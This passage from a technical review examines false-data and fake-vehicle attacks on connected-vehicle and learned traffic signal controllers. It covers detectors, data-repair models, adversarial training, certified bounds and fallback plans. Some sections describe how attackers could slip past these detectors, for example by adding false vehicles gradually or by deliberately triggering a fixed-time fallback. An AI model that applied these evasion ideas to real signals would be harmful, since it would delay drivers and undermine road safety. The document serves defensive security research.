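Vehicles in one lane usually follow each other about two seconds apart, so only about five can join a queue between two decisions ten seconds apart. If a lane's count jumps from 3 to 23, the signal can reject it. An attacker could get past this check by adding five false vehicles before each decision, which would add 20 in only 40 seconds. The signal could also check whether a queue shrinks during a green light, but a real queue behind a crash might not shrink either.

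More checks are possible when the signal receives a separate report from each vehicle. Huang (2020) describes three levels of checks in *Cyber Security of Traffic Signal Control Systems with Connected Vehicles*. The first checks whether the position, speed, acceleration and heading in each individual message are possible. The second compares a vehicle's successive messages, because a car driving at 15 metres per second cannot be 40 metres further on one second later. The third compares vehicles with each other and rejects any vehicle whose path conflicts with those of several others.

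Huang considers these checks easy to defeat, since an attacker can treat them as constraints when calculating a false trajectory. But in Huang's simulation they did hinder the attacker, who tried once per signal cycle to fit a false vehicle between the real ones. When every vehicle was connected, a trajectory that passed the checks and served the attacker's aim existed in only about half of the 300 cycles. When half the vehicles were connected, the gaps between known vehicles were larger and the attacker succeeded in about 70% of cycles. The false vehicle always entered at the same point in the traffic, so an attacker free to choose the moment might have done better.

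### Comparison with roadside sensors

A camera can show whether a reported vehicle exists, but only close to the intersection. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, assumes that cameras reach 91 metres, while radio messages arrive from more than 300 metres away. The most harmful false vehicles are usually near the far end of the radio range, so the paper uses cameras to check nearby vehicles and a model of normal driving to check more distant ones.

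They use Newell's car-following model, in which each driver repeats the path of the car in front, slightly later and slightly further back:

x_follow(t + τ) = x_lead(t) − d.

At speed v, the gap between two cars is vτ + d, where τ is the driver's reaction time, typically 1.0 to 1.7 seconds, and d is the spacing when stationary, typically 6.0 to 9.6 metres. Shen and colleagues call this kind of regularity a traffic invariant.

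Suppose d is 7 metres and a camera shows a car standing 80 metres from the intersection. The next car in the queue should be at 87 metres. If it reports 110 metres, its suspicion score is 23. The detector works outwards, using each car to check the one behind it. A car with no other car close ahead should be moving at free-flowing speed, so one that reports being stopped on an empty road also looks suspicious. Vehicles without radios could be in the gaps, so the detector waits for them to reach the cameras and then calculates where they must have been.

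Odd driving alone does not prove an attack. The detector therefore takes the five most suspicious vehicles and runs I-SIG again without each of them in turn. It flags a vehicle if

(D_with − D_without) / D_with ≥ ε,

where D is the total delay that I-SIG calculates and ε is the alarm threshold. An attacker who wants to cause delay has to affect D, whereas an honest driver who changes lanes at an awkward moment usually does not.

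Shen and colleagues tested the detector on the two I-SIG attacks described earlier, a false late arrival and a false stopped vehicle that suggests a long queue. The false vehicle always ranked among the five most suspicious vehicles, and ranked first in about 90% of the attacked plans. The table shows the share of attacked plans that the full detector caught at different false-alarm rates.

| Vehicles connected | Attack | 7% false alarms | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
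|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Late arrival | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | False queue | 100% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| 50% | False queue | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 78.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | False queue | 95.4% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 69.6% | 0% |

Most of the errors in mixed traffic came from honest drivers who stop in an empty lane while waiting to squeeze into the queue next to it. I-SIG wrongly treats such a car as the end of a long queue. Flagging the driver is a false alarm, but ignoring the car would still improve the signal plan.

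Even camera errors three times the normal size reduced performance only slightly, because a harmful false position was usually more than 18 metres from where the model predicted the car would be.

The detector is too slow to stop the first bad plan. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the calculations took about 15 seconds, and the detector also waited six seconds for vehicles without radios to reach the cameras. Together these just fit into the 22 seconds or more between two I-SIG plans, but by then the signal is already carrying out the plan based on the false data. Shen and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because the attacks took about 18 minutes to cause serious congestion. Waiting only six seconds for vehicles without radios also raised the false-alarm rate, by up to five percentage points.

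Using this detector with a learned signal would take extra work. The Cologne controller receives only totals for each lane, so the roadside unit would have to check individual reports before adding them up. If the roadside unit is compromised and sends a false total, the controller has no individual reports to check. Unlike I-SIG, a learned policy does not calculate the total delay of each plan, so engineers would need a separate traffic model for the detector's second step.

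The attacker in these tests had only one identity. If two false vehicles reported the same long queue, removing one would hardly change the calculated delay, because the other would still report the queue. The detector would have to remove suspicious vehicles in groups.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary data looks like and raises an alarm when new data differs too much, so it doesn't need a list of physical rules.

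Haydari and colleagues tested such detectors on learned signals under the FGSM and JSMA attacks. FGSM changes each input so slightly that a single observation looks normal, so the researchers used sequential detectors, which add up small deviations over time. The best-known method of this kind is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. In its usual form, it keeps a running total

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − k),

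and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Here e is the difference between the reported and the expected value, and k is an allowance for ordinary error. Suppose k is 2 vehicles and h is 10. If a lane's count is 5 too high at every decision, S grows by 3 each time and reaches 12 at the fourth decision, after 40 seconds. If the count is only 2 too high, S never grows.

Their ensemble combines two sequential detectors, a test similar to CUSUM and an autoencoder, which is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal data and rebuilds unusual data poorly. The ensemble performed best across all the attack models and controllers they tried, but their project report gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The attacks altered inputs in ways that an ordinary sender could not, so the result does not show how well the ensemble would catch invented vehicles on one approach.

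Huang's detector has published results, but it protects I-SIG rather than a reinforcement-learning signal. It describes each moment of a vehicle's journey by the vehicle's speed, its gap to the connected vehicle ahead, and the difference between their speeds. Each combination becomes a three-letter "word". A small neural network, adapted from one used for human language, turns every word into 20 numbers, so that similar driving gets similar numbers. The detector then measures the average distance between each pair of trajectories and groups those that are close together. It treats the largest group as genuine and all other trajectories as false.

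Huang tested this at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for connected vehicles, with real radio units and simulated traffic. The attacker could add one false vehicle per signal cycle. Each test lasted an hour, and the table gives the average delay per vehicle in seconds.

| Attack and share connected | No attack | Attack, no detector | Attack with detector | False vehicles caught | Honest vehicles flagged |
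|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late arrival, 100% | 39.5 | 48.6 | 41.0 | 21 of 21 | 1.1% |
| Late arrival, 50% | 43.4 | 51.0 | 44.8 | 30 of 30 | 4.9% |
| False queue, 50% | 43.4 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 20 of 21 | 3.7% |

The detector removed more than 80% of the extra delay from late arrivals but only about half of the smaller delay from false queues. It needs at least three vehicles to compare, and nine of the 30 false vehicles in the false-queue test appeared where there were fewer than three. When only half the vehicles were connected, the system accepted such vehicles without checking them.

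These results may overstate the detector's accuracy. The false vehicles followed Newell's model, while the real ones followed the simulator's own, so the detector may partly have been distinguishing the two driving models. With half the vehicles connected, it flagged 72% of false vehicles that weren't designed to do harm, and Huang attributes some of this to the difference between the models. The method also relies on most of the reported vehicles being real. An attacker with enough identities could make the false vehicles the largest group, and the detector would then discard the real ones.

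Another approach is to wait for signs of congestion. In *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System*, Xiang, Niu and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on images of traffic to predict whether an attack on I-SIG was likely to cause congestion. A second network checks whether the traffic becomes congested, and the system reports an attack only if congestion is both predicted and observed. They describe the system as accurate and timely. Requiring confirmation should prevent some false alarms, but the signal has already acted on the false data by the time congestion appears.

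The controller's actions can also reveal an attack. The detector in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) learns how likely a policy is to follow one action with another, then looks for changes in that pattern. It caught every attack in the video game Pong without a false alarm, but did worse in the game Freeway, where the attacks changed the policy's actions less often.

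Something similar might work in Cologne, where ten invented vehicles per lane cut phase changes in ten minutes from about 49 to 32. But a real shift in traffic towards one road could have the same effect, so the detector would also need to account for which patterns are normal at each time of day.

Researchers have recently tested detectors mostly on other tasks. For example, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes one for robots planning a path. No detector from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been tested on a learned traffic signal that receives reports of vehicles that don't exist.

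### Comparing counts between intersections

Neighbouring signals can check each other's data because every real vehicle on the road between them must have entered it somewhere. Suppose the road from intersection A to intersection B is empty, and A's detectors then count eight vehicles entering it. If B receives a report a minute later of 20 vehicles queued on that road, at least 12 are false or came from a side street.

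Stern and Kiani call this kind of data sharing federation, and their abstract presents it as a way to overcome the weakness of learned signals. However, they did not test federation, which according to CCAT was not part of the simulation. They instead tested pooling rewards between neighbouring intersections, which changes what the controllers learn but does not check any count. Stern calls federation a promising strategy, in which intersections would look for inconsistent counts and average across several of them.

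Averaging the counts would reduce the error from a false count but not remove it. In the example, the average of 8 and 20 is 14, which is still six vehicles too many. Rejecting the false count would work better, provided the system could identify which one was wrong.

Counts from the two ends of a road also differ without an attack, because detectors miss vehicles. If a detector misses 2% of 400 vehicles an hour, the calculated number on the road is off by eight after an hour, so the system has to correct it whenever it can confirm that the road is empty. Roads at the edge of the network have no neighbouring signal to compare with, and an attacker who can falsify data at both ends of a road can make the counts agree. Stern and Kiani's simulated attack sent false data to all four intersections, so federation might not have stopped it unless the false counts contradicted each other.

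### What a 1% false-alarm rate means in a day

A signal that decides every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day. If its false-data detector raises a false alarm on 1% of them, there will be about 86 a day, or one every 17 minutes. A city with 100 such signals would have 8,640 false alarms a day.

Suppose someone attacks one of these signals for an hour every 100 days, and the detector catches 95% of the attacked decisions. In that time it raises 342 correct alarms and about 8,640 false ones, so only 4% of alarms are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to 80%, while catching every attacked decision would barely change it.

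By this measure, the 7% false-alarm rate in the tests by Shen and colleagues is high. I-SIG made 70 to 140 plans in a 4,000-second simulation, or about 1,500 to 3,000 a day, so a 7% rate would mean roughly 100 to 200 false alarms a day at one intersection. A 1% rate would mean 15 to 30, but the detector would then miss between a fifth and a third of attacked plans in mixed traffic.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, and Shen and colleagues also suggest combining results from several plans. If false alarms were independent, the ten-second signal would raise three in a row only about once in 116 days, and would still catch 86% of attacks within their first 30 seconds. But real false alarms are rarely independent, since rain on a camera lens or a crash beyond the stop line can cause an alarm at every decision for an hour.

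### From alarms to revoked credentials

An alarm protects only the intersection that raises it. To stop the sender elsewhere, the intersection has to report the suspicious messages to the authority that manages the certificates. If the authority decides that the sender is misbehaving, it can add the sender's certificates to a revocation list, and receivers with an up-to-date list ignore messages signed with them. Shen and colleagues mention revocation as a possible response to an alarm but did not test it.

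The authority cannot act on a single alarm, because false alarms are too common. In Huang's tests at Mcity, the false-alarm rate ranged from 1.1% to 4.9% per vehicle. A driver who passes 20 equipped intersections a day would be reported by mistake about once every five days at the lowest rate and about once a day at the highest. The authority therefore has to look for vehicles with far more reports than usual. Intersections cannot easily do this themselves, because vehicles keep changing certificates and only the authority can link a vehicle's certificates to each other.

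A car with a faulty satellite receiver would trigger alarms everywhere it went, so a large number of reports does not prove dishonesty. Revoking the car's credentials would protect the signals, but its owner would need a quick way to get it repaired and readmitted. Dishonest reporters could also accuse honest vehicles, so the authority would need evidence from roadside sensors or several independent sources.

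Revocation is also too slow to stop the first false reports, and an attacker with several stolen credentials can switch to another when one is revoked. It is more useful against a driver who cheats on every commute, because that driver leaves a long record and could lose access for their own vehicle.

### An attacker who knows the detector

None of these detectors has been tested against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked and adapted to it. Huang's attacker accounted for the three physical checks but not for the comparison of trajectories. In the Pong experiments, the attacker interfered continuously, and the researchers acknowledge that one who interfered less often could avoid detection.

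False vehicles that are harder to detect usually do less harm. In another of Huang's tests, with every vehicle connected, the detector caught only 14% of false vehicles that had no attack aim, but these drove at normal speed and had little effect on the signal. It caught at least 99% of the other false vehicles, which were made to appear 60 seconds away or at the end of a 30-vehicle queue. Huang did not test milder aims, such as arriving 20 seconds late, so it is still unknown how much delay an attacker could cause without being noticed.

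In the Cologne results for invented queues, each false vehicle per lane added about a second to the average wait. If the CUSUM test in the earlier example held the attacker to two false vehicles per lane, the average wait would rise from 5.3 to about 7.3 seconds. If a looser threshold allowed five, the wait would nearly double. These rough estimates assume that the added wait stays proportional to the number of false vehicles when that number is small. Saleh and colleagues would have to confirm this with a test against an adaptive attacker, which they recommend.

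The second step in Shen and colleagues' detector sets a firmer limit. If the threshold ε is 5% and every vehicle is connected, a single false vehicle that passes this step can raise the delay calculated for a plan by at most about 5.3%. This limit covers only one vehicle and one plan, so several false vehicles, or one that returns at every plan, could do more harm.

An attacker could also learn by trial and error how much false data to send. Irfan and colleagues trained a program to find the most effective rate of adding Sybil vehicles. If such a program added them gradually, a check on sudden jumps would probably miss them. The attacker could also train the program to avoid the detector by penalizing it for each alarm.

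Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, trained an attacker and a detector against each other in this way. They studied navigation apps rather than traffic signals. The attacker makes some roads look slower than they are, so that drivers take worse routes. The detector receives the reported travel times from the last few steps and decides whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack, and a false one has a fixed cost. The detector is trained to minimise

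total travel time + C × number of false alarms,

while the attacker is trained to maximise total travel time. The attacker has no fixed budget, because a larger lie is more likely to end the attack.

Training starts with no attack and no detector. In each round, the program trains an attacker against the current detectors, then a detector against the current attackers, and adds both to its collection. It then calculates how often each side should use each of its strategies. Training stops when neither side can gain much by changing, which is an approximate Nash equilibrium. Mixing strategies can help the detector because an attacker who knows a fixed threshold can falsify data right up to that limit without being caught.

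The researchers tested the method on two artificial road networks and a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Against the strongest attacker they could train, total travel time was 4%, 34% and 14% lower with their detector than with the best alternative. The attack still caused considerable delay, probably adding 35%, 24% and 38% to normal travel time. Eghtesad and colleagues write in their results that the detector limits the deviation from normal travel time "by" these percentages, but in their conclusion they write "to" 34%. "To" is probably correct, because the figures come from a comparison with traffic under no attack.

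The attacker in this game knew the position and destination of every vehicle. A roadside sender would know far less, so a real attack might do less damage. But the equilibrium is only approximate, so a better attacker than the trained one might exist.

To train a similar detector for a traffic signal, an operator would have to choose C, the penalty for a false alarm. If an alarm only makes the signal ignore one lane's reports for a minute, C is small and the detector can be sensitive. If an alarm puts the intersection on a fixed-time plan for the rest of the day, C is much larger, and the detector would have to miss more small falsifications.

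## Can a signal keep working on corrupted data?

In simulation, signals trained with reinforcement learning can keep traffic moving fairly well when their data is noisy or partly missing. Nobody has shown that this works when someone keeps reporting a believable queue that isn't there. Engineers can repair the data before the controller uses it, make the controller less sensitive to errors, or limit the harm a wrong decision can do. Most test results are for data repair, and the limits on harm are mostly still proposals.

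### How a diffusion model repairs an observation

To train a diffusion model, a neural network that recovers clean data from noisy data, a program takes a true traffic observation x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

x_k = √ā_k · x₀ + √(1 − ā_k) · ε.

The number ā_k falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step k rises, so later steps contain less traffic and more noise. The network receives x_k and estimates the noise. Rearranging the formula then gives an estimate of the clean observation,

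x̂₀ = (x_k − √(1 − ā_k) · ε̂) / √ā_k,

where ε̂ is the estimated noise. Suppose a scaled queue is 0.50, ā_k is 0.64 and the noise is 0.30. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.58. If the network estimates the noise at 0.25, the repaired value is (0.58 − 0.6 × 0.25) / 0.8 = 0.54.

The network can make such estimates because traffic data follows patterns. If a lane held four, five and six vehicles at the last three decisions and has had a red light since, a report of one vehicle is probably wrong.

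The program cleans a noisy observation by removing the estimated noise in several small steps. It fills a gap by starting with pure noise in place of the missing numbers and putting the measured numbers back at every step, so that the generated values have to fit the measured ones.

### DiffLight and RobustLight

*DiffLight* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to fill in missing data and choose phases. The model learns from recorded traffic, which avoids experiments on real roads with incomplete data. At each decision, it fills in the missing counts and generates the next few observations, conditioned on high rewards. A second network then infers which phase would lead from the present observation to the next generated one. For example, if the northern queue has six vehicles now and none in the generated observation, the network picks a phase that serves the north. Neighbouring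 intersections exchange estimates during this process, which helps an intersection that has no data of its own.

When data is missing, the reward is missing too. Filling it in with zeros can mislead the model, because the reward depends on queue length and a zero may look like an empty road. DiffLight leaves the missing rewards out instead. On a simulated network in Jinan with half the data missing at random, this cut the average travel time from 374 to 290 seconds.

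When the share of missing data rose from 10% to 50%, DiffLight's travel time on that network increased by only 18 seconds, from 272 to 290. A competing diffusion method went from 261 to 518 seconds. DiffLight was less dependable when whole intersections had no data. With a quarter of intersections missing data, it had the shortest travel times on three of five datasets, but the best alternative was 30 and 50 seconds faster on the other two. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested only these two patterns of missing data and did not test false data.

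In *RobustLight*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended data repair to cover attacks. Their diffusion model repairs observations before they reach an existing controller, so engineers don't have to retrain it. The researchers report improvements of up to 50.43% over the baseline.

### MDRC

RobustLight needs a separate model for each city, and it can take more than a second to repair one observation. Li and colleagues designed MDRC, published in September 2026, to work in new cities and to run faster. It works in four steps:

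1. A separate detector flags the current data as suspect.
2. MDRC takes the suspect observation, several earlier ones and the last phase.
3. Its diffusion model removes noise or fills in missing values, skipping many of the usual steps to save time.
4. The unchanged controller chooses a phase based on the repaired observation.

To prepare the model for new cities, the researchers use a training method called Reptile. From shared weights θ, the program trains briefly on each city i to get adjusted weights φ_i, then moves the shared weights a little towards their average:

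θ ← θ + μ · average(φ_i − θ).

If one weight is 0.50, and training moves it to 0.60 for Jinan and 0.80 for Hangzhou, the average change is 0.20. With μ = 0.1, the shared weight moves by a tenth of that, to 0.52. Starting from the shared weights, the model can adapt to a new city with as few as 50 or 100 samples.

MDRC reduced average travel time by 6.77% under random noise and policy-aware attacks, and by 12.75% when sensors on one or two sides of the intersections failed. The 12.75% reduction is relative to RobustLight, not to unrepaired data. The 6.77% reduction seems to be too, because the largest gain quoted with it, 26.18%, matches MDRC's lead over RobustLight in the same test. The table shows some of the best and worst average travel times, in seconds. MAD and MinQ are the policy-aware attacks described earlier.

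| Controller, dataset and problem | No repair | RobustLight | MDRC | Fixed-time plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLight, Jinan 1, MinQ attack | 521 | 388 | 286 | 428 |
| MPLight, Jinan 1, uniform noise | 418 | 363 | 400 | 428 |
| MPLight, Hangzhou 1, MAD attack | 314 | 318 | 331 | 496 |
| Max-pressure, Jinan 2, uniform noise | 307 | 307 | 321 | 369 |
| MPLight, Hangzhou 1, half the sensor data missing | 868 | 825 | 395 | 496 |
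| Max-pressure, Jinan 2, half the sensor data missing | 1,210 | 756 | 912 | 369 |

Under attack, MDRC outperforms RobustLight mostly when the attack is random noise. On the Jinan and Hangzhou datasets, with the two learned controllers, MDRC did better in 36 of 40 tests with random noise. But RobustLight did better in 22 of 39 tests with policy-aware attacks, usually by less than 5%. (This count omits a fortieth result, which contains an obvious misprint.) RobustLight also did better in 9 of the 30 tests with failed sensors.

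In some tests, including two in the table, the signal did better without repair. Repair introduces its own errors, which can outweigh the errors it removes when the controller already works well on the bad data.

When half the sensor data was missing, the fixed-time plan beat the repaired signal in 6 of 15 tests. An operator would therefore need to know how well the repair works on a particular network before choosing it over a plan that needs no sensors.

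### What the MDRC tests leave open

MDRC relies on a separate detector to identify false data. In most of the tests, Li and colleagues assumed that the corrupted data had already been detected and applied the repair directly. In a further test, half the sensor data was missing and a simulated detector found only some of the gaps. On the first Jinan dataset, average travel time was 704 seconds without repair, 485 when the detector found 60% of the gaps and 386 when it found 80%. The fixed-time plan averaged 428 seconds, so whether repair was worthwhile there depended on how many gaps the detector found. The detector never flagged a working sensor, so the test does not show what happens when a false alarm causes MDRC to alter correct data.

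Transfer to a new city can fail too. On a large simulated network in New York with a quarter of the sensor data missing, MDRC did worse than RobustLight when MDRC had no local data to adapt to. Li and colleagues suspect that the controller, which combines data from many intersections, spread errors from those whose data had been badly repaired.

The hardware test at a real intersection used four roadside radars, a small roadside computer, a server and a commercial signal controller. Over 9.16 hours and 32,389 one-second cycles, the system had a decision available 99.79% of the time and never recommended a phase outside the permitted plan. Each decision took about 38 milliseconds, including 28 for the repair, which the researchers timed separately and added to the rest. The test shows that the equipment can work together fast enough, but it did not include an attack or compare traffic delay.

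In a separate test, the researchers hid half of the 12 channels in an hour of real detector data. MDRC reconstructed much of the missing pattern. This is better evidence than a test on simulated counts, though no signal acted on the repaired data.

No attacker was trained against the repair step. MAD and MinQ search for data that misleads the controller, but an attacker could treat the repair and the controller as one system and search for data that still misleads the controller after repair. A plausible false queue is an obvious candidate. If the reported count in a lane rises from 3 to 8, 13, 18 and 23 at successive decisions, the earlier reports support the latest one, and a model of normal traffic is unlikely to reduce it. The repair step could also wrongly reduce the count for a real queue, such as one behind a crash.

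Li and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the distribution of repaired observations and that of true ones. A single repair can still be badly wrong, so the bound doesn't exclude either mistake. One part of the bound also grows if the repair process starts from unsuitable data, which an attacker may be able to supply.

### Training the policy on false data

In adversarial training, a controller practises on false data so that it learns to choose well despite it. At each step, an attacking program picks the most harmful change it is allowed to make, the controller chooses a phase, and the reward depends on the true traffic. The goal is

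max_θ min_δ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where θ stands for the controller's weights and δ for the false part of the observations, which has to stay within the attack budget. Saleh and colleagues propose such training for signals like the one in Cologne but have not tested it. Training on broken sensors, covered earlier, is a milder version because broken sensors do not seek out the policy's weak points.

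Ordinary training can leave such weak points even when it appears successful. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) gives an example in which the average training error is as small as desired, yet the Q-values are clearly wrong in a narrow band of states. An attacker who can push the observation into that band could exploit the error.

Adversarial training can't supply information that the observation lacks. If three real vehicles and 20 invented ones produce the same 16 numbers as 23 real vehicles, the controller has to choose the same phase in both cases. In the Cologne attack, the first vehicle's reported wait stayed accurate, so a controller could learn to discount a long queue with a short wait. This defense wouldn't work against an attacker who inflated the wait as well. It would also make the controller react more slowly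 when a large group of real vehicles arrived.

### Guarantees for small errors

Some researchers calculate how far each action's value could fall if the observation were wrong by a limited amount. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a trained Q-network. For each action a, they calculate a guaranteed lower bound

Q_L(a) ≤ Q(s, a) for every state s within ε of the observation,

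and choose the action with the highest bound.

To find the bound, they pass a range of possible inputs through the network instead of a single observation. In many networks, each unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. If a unit's input range lies entirely above or below zero, its behaviour is certain. If the range includes zero, the method encloses the unit's output between two straight lines, which loosens the final bound. Larger input errors leave more units uncertain, so the guarantee weakens quickly.

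The invented scoring formula from earlier shows why the size of the errors matters. North–south scored 4.00 and east–west 3.65. Each score is 10 times the sum of two scaled queues plus 5 times the sum of two scaled waits. If every input could be wrong by up to 0.005, which is 0.2 of a vehicle or one second of waiting, each score could be off by up to 0.005 × (2 × 10 + 2 × 5) = 0.15. North–south would then score at least 3.85 and east–west at most 3.80, so north–south is certain to be the better choice.

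Now suppose up to twenty of the vehicles reported in the eastern lane could be invented, a hundred times the queue error in the first case. If the lane's reported queue is 24, east–west scores 8.65, but its true score could be anywhere from 3.65 to 8.65. North–south's score of 4.00 lies inside that range, so either phase could be better.

The controller could still compare the lowest possible scores, 4.00 and 3.65, and correctly choose north–south. But it would not normally know which approach had false data. To be safe, it would have to subtract twenty vehicles from every queue, counting any queue of twenty or fewer as zero. With accurate data, it would then compare scores based only on waiting times, 1.75 and 1.65. This would protect it from twenty invented vehicles, but it would also make it ignore most real queues.

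Later work has improved the calculations without removing this difficulty. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a method that also gives a certificate of how good the chosen action is. The method reduced collisions in a simulated collision-avoidance task and earned more reward in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, but neither task involved a traffic signal.

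*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) certifies an action by checking that no permitted error in the observed state would make the Q-network choose a different one. If the choice can't change, neither can the immediate reward or the next state. Bounding the total reward over many decisions is much harder, because one wrong action changes every state that follows. At a traffic signal, one wrong green phase could leave a queue that makes the next several decisions harder.

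### A planner that resisted one attack

Training signals to cooperate may also help them recover from an attack. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Signal Planning for Resisting Congestion Attack in Green Transportation*, Li, Niu and colleagues replaced I-SIG's planning program with four learned agents, one for each intersection in a simulated network. Each agent receives the number of queued vehicles for each phase and the average delay from all four intersections, then sets the length of every green. An attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and the reward falls as delays and queuing times rise.

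The researchers then repeated the "last vehicle" attack on one intersection. Delay there rose by 156.62% under I-SIG's planner but stayed about the same under the learned agents. Under attack, total delay was up to 64.33% lower with the agents than with I-SIG's planner. It was already up to 44.24% lower without an attack, so only part of the gap comes from resistance to false data.

Earlier researchers designed this attack to exploit I-SIG's use of arrival times. The learned agents use the number of queued vehicles instead, so one false vehicle barely changes their input. An attacker who faked twenty queued vehicles might do far more harm, but Li, Niu and colleagues did not test this.

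### Limiting the weight of unverified reports

If a signal cannot tell which reports are false, it can limit how much any of them count. Al Mallah and colleagues set these limits by solving the zero-sum game mentioned earlier. For each road i, they calculate the spare capacity θ_i − f_i, the difference between the road's maximum flow and its present flow. This is roughly how much false traffic an attacker could add without exceeding the road's capacity. The signal chooses weights β_i that add up to 1 and minimise

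max_i β_i · (θ_i − f_i).

The best solution makes weight times spare capacity the same for every road, so a road with twice as much spare capacity gets half the weight. Suppose two roads can each carry 1,800 vehicles an hour and now carry 1,200 and 1,500. Their spare capacities are 600 and 300, so their weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and both products are 200.

In their Montréal simulation, the weights set the share of vehicles that the learned controller used to calculate the average speed on each of 12 road segments. An average can stay accurate when it uses only some of the vehicles, but a vehicle count would shrink along with the weight. The method would therefore need changes before it could protect a signal like the one in Cologne.

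False vehicles could also distort the weights if a signal had to estimate the present flow from reports. They would make a quiet road seem busy, reduce its apparent spare capacity and give its reports more weight. The simulated attacker did not exploit this. It targeted the phase where it could cause the largest delay and did not adapt to the defence.

A simpler proposal is to cap the number of vehicles that no sensor has confirmed:

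count used = confirmed vehicles + min(unconfirmed vehicles, c).

If the cap c is five, an attacker who can only send false reports can add at most five vehicles to a lane's count. But a real queue of 15 connected vehicles beyond the cameras' range would also count as five. In Cologne, where the signal has no sensors, the controller could not distinguish a queue of six from one of thirty. Nobody appears to have tested such a cap on a learned signal.

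### Maximum waits

A signal could also guarantee each approach a green within a set time, whatever the policy chooses. Designs with a fixed order of phases already do this. For other controllers, this defence against false data is still a proposal.

The guarantee has to cover the length of the green as well as the wait for it. Suppose false vehicles keep the Cologne signal green for one road, and a rule forces it to give the crossing road one ten-second turn every minute. After three seconds of yellow, seven seconds of green remain. If one vehicle per lane passes every two seconds, about 3.5 vehicles per lane get through each minute, or 210 an hour. If more than that arrive, the queue keeps growing even though the signal meets the rule, and drivers at the back wait much longer than a minute.

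An attacker can also exploit the rule. If a single report is enough to get a green light, one fake vehicle on an empty side road could take ten seconds from everyone else every minute. The signal could require a detector to confirm the vehicle first, but a failed detector might then leave a real driver waiting indefinitely.

### Switching to a simpler controller

When an alarm sounds, a signal could switch automatically to a fixed-time plan, which uses no live data. *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* cites a result showing that if demand is within the plan's capacity, traffic settles into the same repeating pattern regardless of the starting queues. Queues left by the attack would therefore clear eventually if engineers calculated the plan from accurate counts.

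Switching to a fixed-time plan after an alarm is worthwhile only if enough alarms are real. Suppose a good fixed-time plan in Cologne gives an average wait of 10 seconds, the estimate used earlier. During an attack with up to twenty invented vehicles per lane, switching would cut the wait from 27.2 to 10 seconds, saving 17.2 seconds. After a false alarm, it would raise the wait from 5.3 to 10 seconds, adding 4.7 seconds. If the signal stays on the plan equally long in both cases, switching helps on average only when more than 4.7 / (4.7 + 17.2) = 21% of alarms are real. In the previous section's example of a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, only 4% of alarms were real. The signal would need a better detector, or would have to wait for several alarms in a row before switching.

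An attacker might also trigger the switch on purpose, with almost no effort. A single absurd report, such as forty vehicles appearing at once, could put the signal on a fixed-time plan for an hour. With the good plan, this would nearly double the average wait. With the poor plan that Saleh and colleagues simulated, the switch would lengthen the wait more than any of their simulated attacks from a single approach.

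An attacker would gain less from a partial switch. The signal could ignore only the suspect approach's reports and replace them with a loop detector's count or the usual count for that time of day. Max-pressure control could instead take over the whole intersection, but it needs queue data from sensors the attacker cannot reach. Nobody appears to have tested an automatic switch of either kind on a learned signal under attack.
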